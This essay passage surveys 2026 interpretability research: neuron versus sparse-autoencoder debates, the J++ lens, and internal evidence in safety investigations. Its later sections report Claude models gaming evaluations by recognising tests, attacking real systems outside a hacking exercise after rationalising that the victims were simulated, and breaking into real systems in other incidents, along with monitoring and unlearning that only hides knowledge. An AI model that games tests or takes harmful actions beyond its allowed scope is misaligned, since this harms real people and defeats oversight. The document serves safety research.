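Anthropic's reasons had more to do with urgency. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work that could affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Developers monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Several Claude models have also attacked real computer systems, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

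Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the announcement, adds that researchers had come to doubt whether anyone could fully reverse-engineer a large network soon. It also says Anthropic doesn't yet consider activation monitoring reliable enough to be a main safeguard, though it can catch problems that other monitoring misses. Anthropic therefore has little time left to meet Amodei's 2027 target.

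Anthropic has continued much of its earlier work, including basic research on how models think. In June 2026, researchers in its fellowship programme presented a new kind of sparse autoencoder. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on Anthropic's inspection of its model Claude Mythos Preview, lists features that the company found with an autoencoder, including ones labelled "strategic manipulation" and "security bypass".

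It is too early to say whether either change was wise. DeepMind's change is a year old, and by Anthropic's own timescale, the earliest fair check would be in mid-2027. Both teams also kept their old tools when they changed goals, so the changes don't amount to churn.

### One tool built on another

A small project from October 2026 passes two of the three tests for compounding. Anthropic had introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which translates activations in the middle of a model into words to show which concepts the model is representing there. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in one vector changes when each number in another changes slightly. The J-lens averages these tables over many positions in many texts with equal weight, so a few very noisy positions can spoil the average.

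The new version, J++, first sorts the activations into clusters and calculates a separate table *J*ₖ for each. It then combines them as

*J* = Σₖ *c*ₖ*J*ₖ

where training sets the weights *c*ₖ. In practice, the weights mostly serve to discard the clusters that produce poor translations. J++ also uses an improvement from another variant, the R-lens. In Anthropic's tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens. Anyone who already uses the J-lens can switch to J++ without changing anything else.

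This is clear reuse with a measured gain, although the people who built the lens also ran the tests. Nobody yet knows whether researchers using a different tool would confirm findings made with the lens. Each step took months or less, while each new generation of GCaMP took years.

### The case for legible artificial neurons

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because they thought single units were too muddled to study. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving the features directions that overlap. Two units could represent three features as arrows 120 degrees apart:

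(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87), (−0.5, −0.87)

Each feature then disturbs the other two by half its strength, which does little harm if they rarely occur together. But the first unit takes part in all three features, so someone who looked only at that unit would see them mixed together, even though the features are distinct.

The best-known evidence came from the vision model InceptionV1. In 2019, Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata found a feature for cars that seemed to spread into a set of units for dogs. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature among the dog units so that later units could retrieve it.

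Cammarata no longer believes this. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability startup Goodfire, wrote that no later unit retrieves the car from that combination and that he knows of no second published circuit with the same pattern. For the purposes of compounding, this counts as a withdrawn finding, because one of the two people who made it has rejected it. Anyone could have downloaded InceptionV1 and checked, yet the original interpretation lasted about seven years.

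Cammarata attributes InceptionV1's hard-to-interpret units to its architecture and to weak tools. He retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements designed to help deep networks learn. In the last layer, almost none of the original model's units were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% of the new model's. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Units in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as all cars rather than one kind of car. Under the superposition hypothesis, they should have combined more unrelated concepts instead.

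He also has a different explanation for units that seem to do several things. He thinks a unit's role branches out during training. One unit in a language model responded first to "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last examples would think they were unrelated.

His figures for language models are striking:

| Year | Model | How researchers judged the units | Result |
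|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A small one-layer model at Anthropic | A rater scored each one from 0 to 14 | The median score was 0, meaning the rater had no idea what the unit did |
| 2023 | OpenAI's automated interpretability project | The project's most generous measure | About 1.7% interpretable |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Goodfire's preliminary audits | About 90% have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood |

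The 1.7% and 90% results used different models, tools and definitions of success, so the increase doesn't measure progress. GENIE's engineers avoided this problem by testing old indicators alongside new ones. Goodfire could do the same by running its 2026 audit on the models from 2023.

Even the things being counted are different. In many current models, a unit's activation is

*a* = SiLU(*g*·*x*) × (*u*·*x*)

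where *x* is the input to the layer and *g* and *u* are weights. The function SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero, so the first factor acts as a gate. The unit then adds *a* times a fixed vector *w* to the model's running total. If *g*·*x* is 4 and *u*·*x* is −3, *a* is about −11.8, so the unit pushes strongly in the direction opposite to *w*. Cammarata counts the positive and negative sides, which he calls poles, separately. A unit that does one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative would therefore count as two clean poles.

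He accepts that the figure depends on how many weak activations the audit includes and on what counts as one job. Early readers asked for a number, and he intends it as a rough guide.

### Testing the claim

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also from Goodfire and with Cammarata as a coauthor, provides more detailed evidence. The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which many of the units are divided into groups called experts and a router chooses a few experts for each token. When the team kept only the strongest 7.8% of the activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9%.

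AI agents then ran experiments on individual units and wrote a description of each. The researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

- Another model used a description to predict whether the unit would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model used the description to simulate the unit's activation on each token. Putting the simulated values back into the network repaired 73% of the restorable damage from ablating the unit.
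- A model used the description to write text that activated the unit more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% figure is the least impressive, because a passage that activates a unit for Colorado is easy to tell from random text. Heap and colleagues also found features in random networks that scored well on a similar test. The repair test is harder to pass because it measures whether the description captures what the rest of the network uses. If ablating some units raises the error from 2.00 to 2.10, and the best possible simulation would bring it back to 2.02, a score of 73% means the description brings it back to about 2.04. But the repair test covers only strong activations, which are easier to describe.

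Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed buying or partnering with the company, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire's commercial interest makes tests by other people more valuable, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

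*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In all four families of ordinary models, larger models needed a smaller share of their units, as Goodfire's view would suggest, but a larger number of them. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its units for each token, or about 14,000, while the largest needed 21.5%, or about 286,000. Reading descriptions of all 286,000 at one per second would take more than three days without a break. Legible units therefore don't make the whole network easy to follow, though a circuit for one particular behaviour may be far smaller.

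The same tests suggest that the units may look clean partly because of the router. A unit in an expert receives only the tokens that the router sends to that expert, so it has less chance to respond to anything else. When an ordinary clustering program sorted the tokens in two mixture-of-experts models, the units looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai hasn't tried this on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

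testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts Goodfire used. Safety researchers worry most about unusual situations, so the post proposes testing the descriptions on gibberish, on attempts to get around a model's safeguards and on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself. A useful explanation should also tell researchers more about what the model will do than they could learn by reading the prompt.

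Other work supports part of Goodfire's case. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that units could represent a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features can. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what units contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One unit in a Llama model responds to both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. It promotes the word "John" in both cases, which explains the pairing. Units added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer. Shone and Dunlap did this work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic and read the units' outputs with the J-lens, which is another case of reuse.

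*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, however, reports that units were a poor basis for explaining AlexNet, an early vision model, and that combinations of units worked better. This result fits Cammarata's view that older architectures produced muddled units, but it is evidence against any claim that units are interpretable in networks generally.

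*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* also explains that units can respond to several features without superposition. A network with two features and two units doesn't need superposition, but if each feature's direction mixes the two units, both units will respond to both features. Showing that the car circuit was misread therefore removes one piece of evidence for superposition, but doesn't prove that superposition never happens.

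### Better tools or a wasted detour

Both views of units are old. Barez and colleagues note that Geoffrey Hinton was writing in 1986 about concepts spread across many units. In 2015 and 2016, researchers found single units that tracked quotation marks, brackets and the length of a line. The field later turned to features, and some researchers are now returning to units.

Neuroscientists also moved beyond the single cell, but they did so because new instruments let them record whole populations of cells, and their earlier findings about single cells still held. Interpretability researchers moved from units to features mainly because of how they interpreted the units. If they misread that evidence, their reason for moving is much weaker.

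The years spent on autoencoders weren't wasted. Cammarata found that the last layers of the original InceptionV1 are still messy when he retrains it, so looking for an alternative to units was reasonable at the time. Some methods also carried over. Goodfire tests descriptions by using them to simulate a unit's activity, as OpenAI's project did in 2023. Goodfire's study deals with only one part of each layer in a language model. Researchers may still need autoencoders for the running total that connects the layers, which is a vector with no obvious units of its own.

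Researchers could have avoided relying so heavily on one circuit. They did not check whether anything downstream used the information, a question neuroscientists have long known to ask about signals they can decode from the brain. Researchers could settle the practical question by comparing units and autoencoder features on the same tasks in the same models. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study of the 90% claim, which would help answer the scientific question.

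### Internal evidence in safety investigations

The clearest case of internal evidence changing a safety assessment dates from 2025. When Anthropic ran its usual tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Researchers found a direction in its activations that represented awareness of being tested. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

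The 8% isn't an exact measure of how the model behaves in real use, because the subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness and may have changed other things. But it was enough to show that the 0% couldn't be trusted. Getting this result didn't require a complete account of the model, or even a sparse autoencoder.

Developers use "unlearning" to train dangerous knowledge out of a model. They usually test the result by asking the model questions, but a model that still contains the knowledge without giving the answers can get the same score as one that has lost it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) compared units in models that had supposedly unlearned facts about cybersecurity with the same units in the original models. It concluded that most of the methods tested seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. This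 matters most for open models, because anyone who downloads one can try to recover the hidden knowledge. Researchers can also look for hidden knowledge without examining a model's internals, by rewording the questions or retraining the model slightly, but internal evidence helps explain how each unlearning method works.

In another of their tests, units chosen for what they respond to detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually not as well as a simpler method, a classifier trained on labelled examples. A company that already has good examples of what it wants to catch may not need to understand individual units.

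Outsiders can also learn a lot without access to a model's internals. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a simulated hacking exercise with a live internet connection. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

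For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the exercise in simulation, read the model's reasoning and asked it questions. The model often decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers identified this serious problem from the model's words and actions alone. They also warn that invalid justifications could make models harder to monitor, which is an argument for having internal evidence as well.

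Anthropic also used transcripts to find four earlier incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three of them. The company came across the fourth while collecting transcripts for an outside evaluator. It then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, but found no other cases as serious. Interpretability may help explain such incidents once they have been found.

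These cases are too few and too recent to show how often internal evidence changes a conclusion. Companies are also more likely to publish investigations where such evidence helped. A fair record would include every investigation that used interpretability, even those where it added nothing.

### When AI agents do the research

The debate about units moved much faster than comparable debates in neuroscience. Goodfire published its detailed study on 10 November 2026. A critic questioned the study's choice of texts four days later, Shone and Dunlap published their results on 23 November, and inneratom-ai published its test of 23 models on 28 November. Seven years passed between the dead salmon study and the largest null control for fMRI.

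AI agents could widen this gap. They already write descriptions of units for Goodfire and helped Shone and Dunlap choose which units to study. Sina reports that agents at Anthropic have had early success locating parts of a model involved in alignment problems. Neuroscientists can't automate their work to the same extent, because animal experiments still take weeks or months. If agents can run thousands of experiments in a day, researchers may learn very little from a decade of neuroscience about how long the same progress will take in interpretability.

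More experiments don't necessarily speed up progress, because agents can also produce false findings faster. An AI judge may accept a wrong AI-written description because it makes the same mistake as the AI that wrote it. Goodfire's repair test is a better safeguard because its score is determined by the network's own error.

People can still check a random sample of the descriptions, however many the agents write. If they test 300 and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% are wrong (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). They would have to test each description with an intervention and choose the sample from all the units, including those the agents failed to describe.
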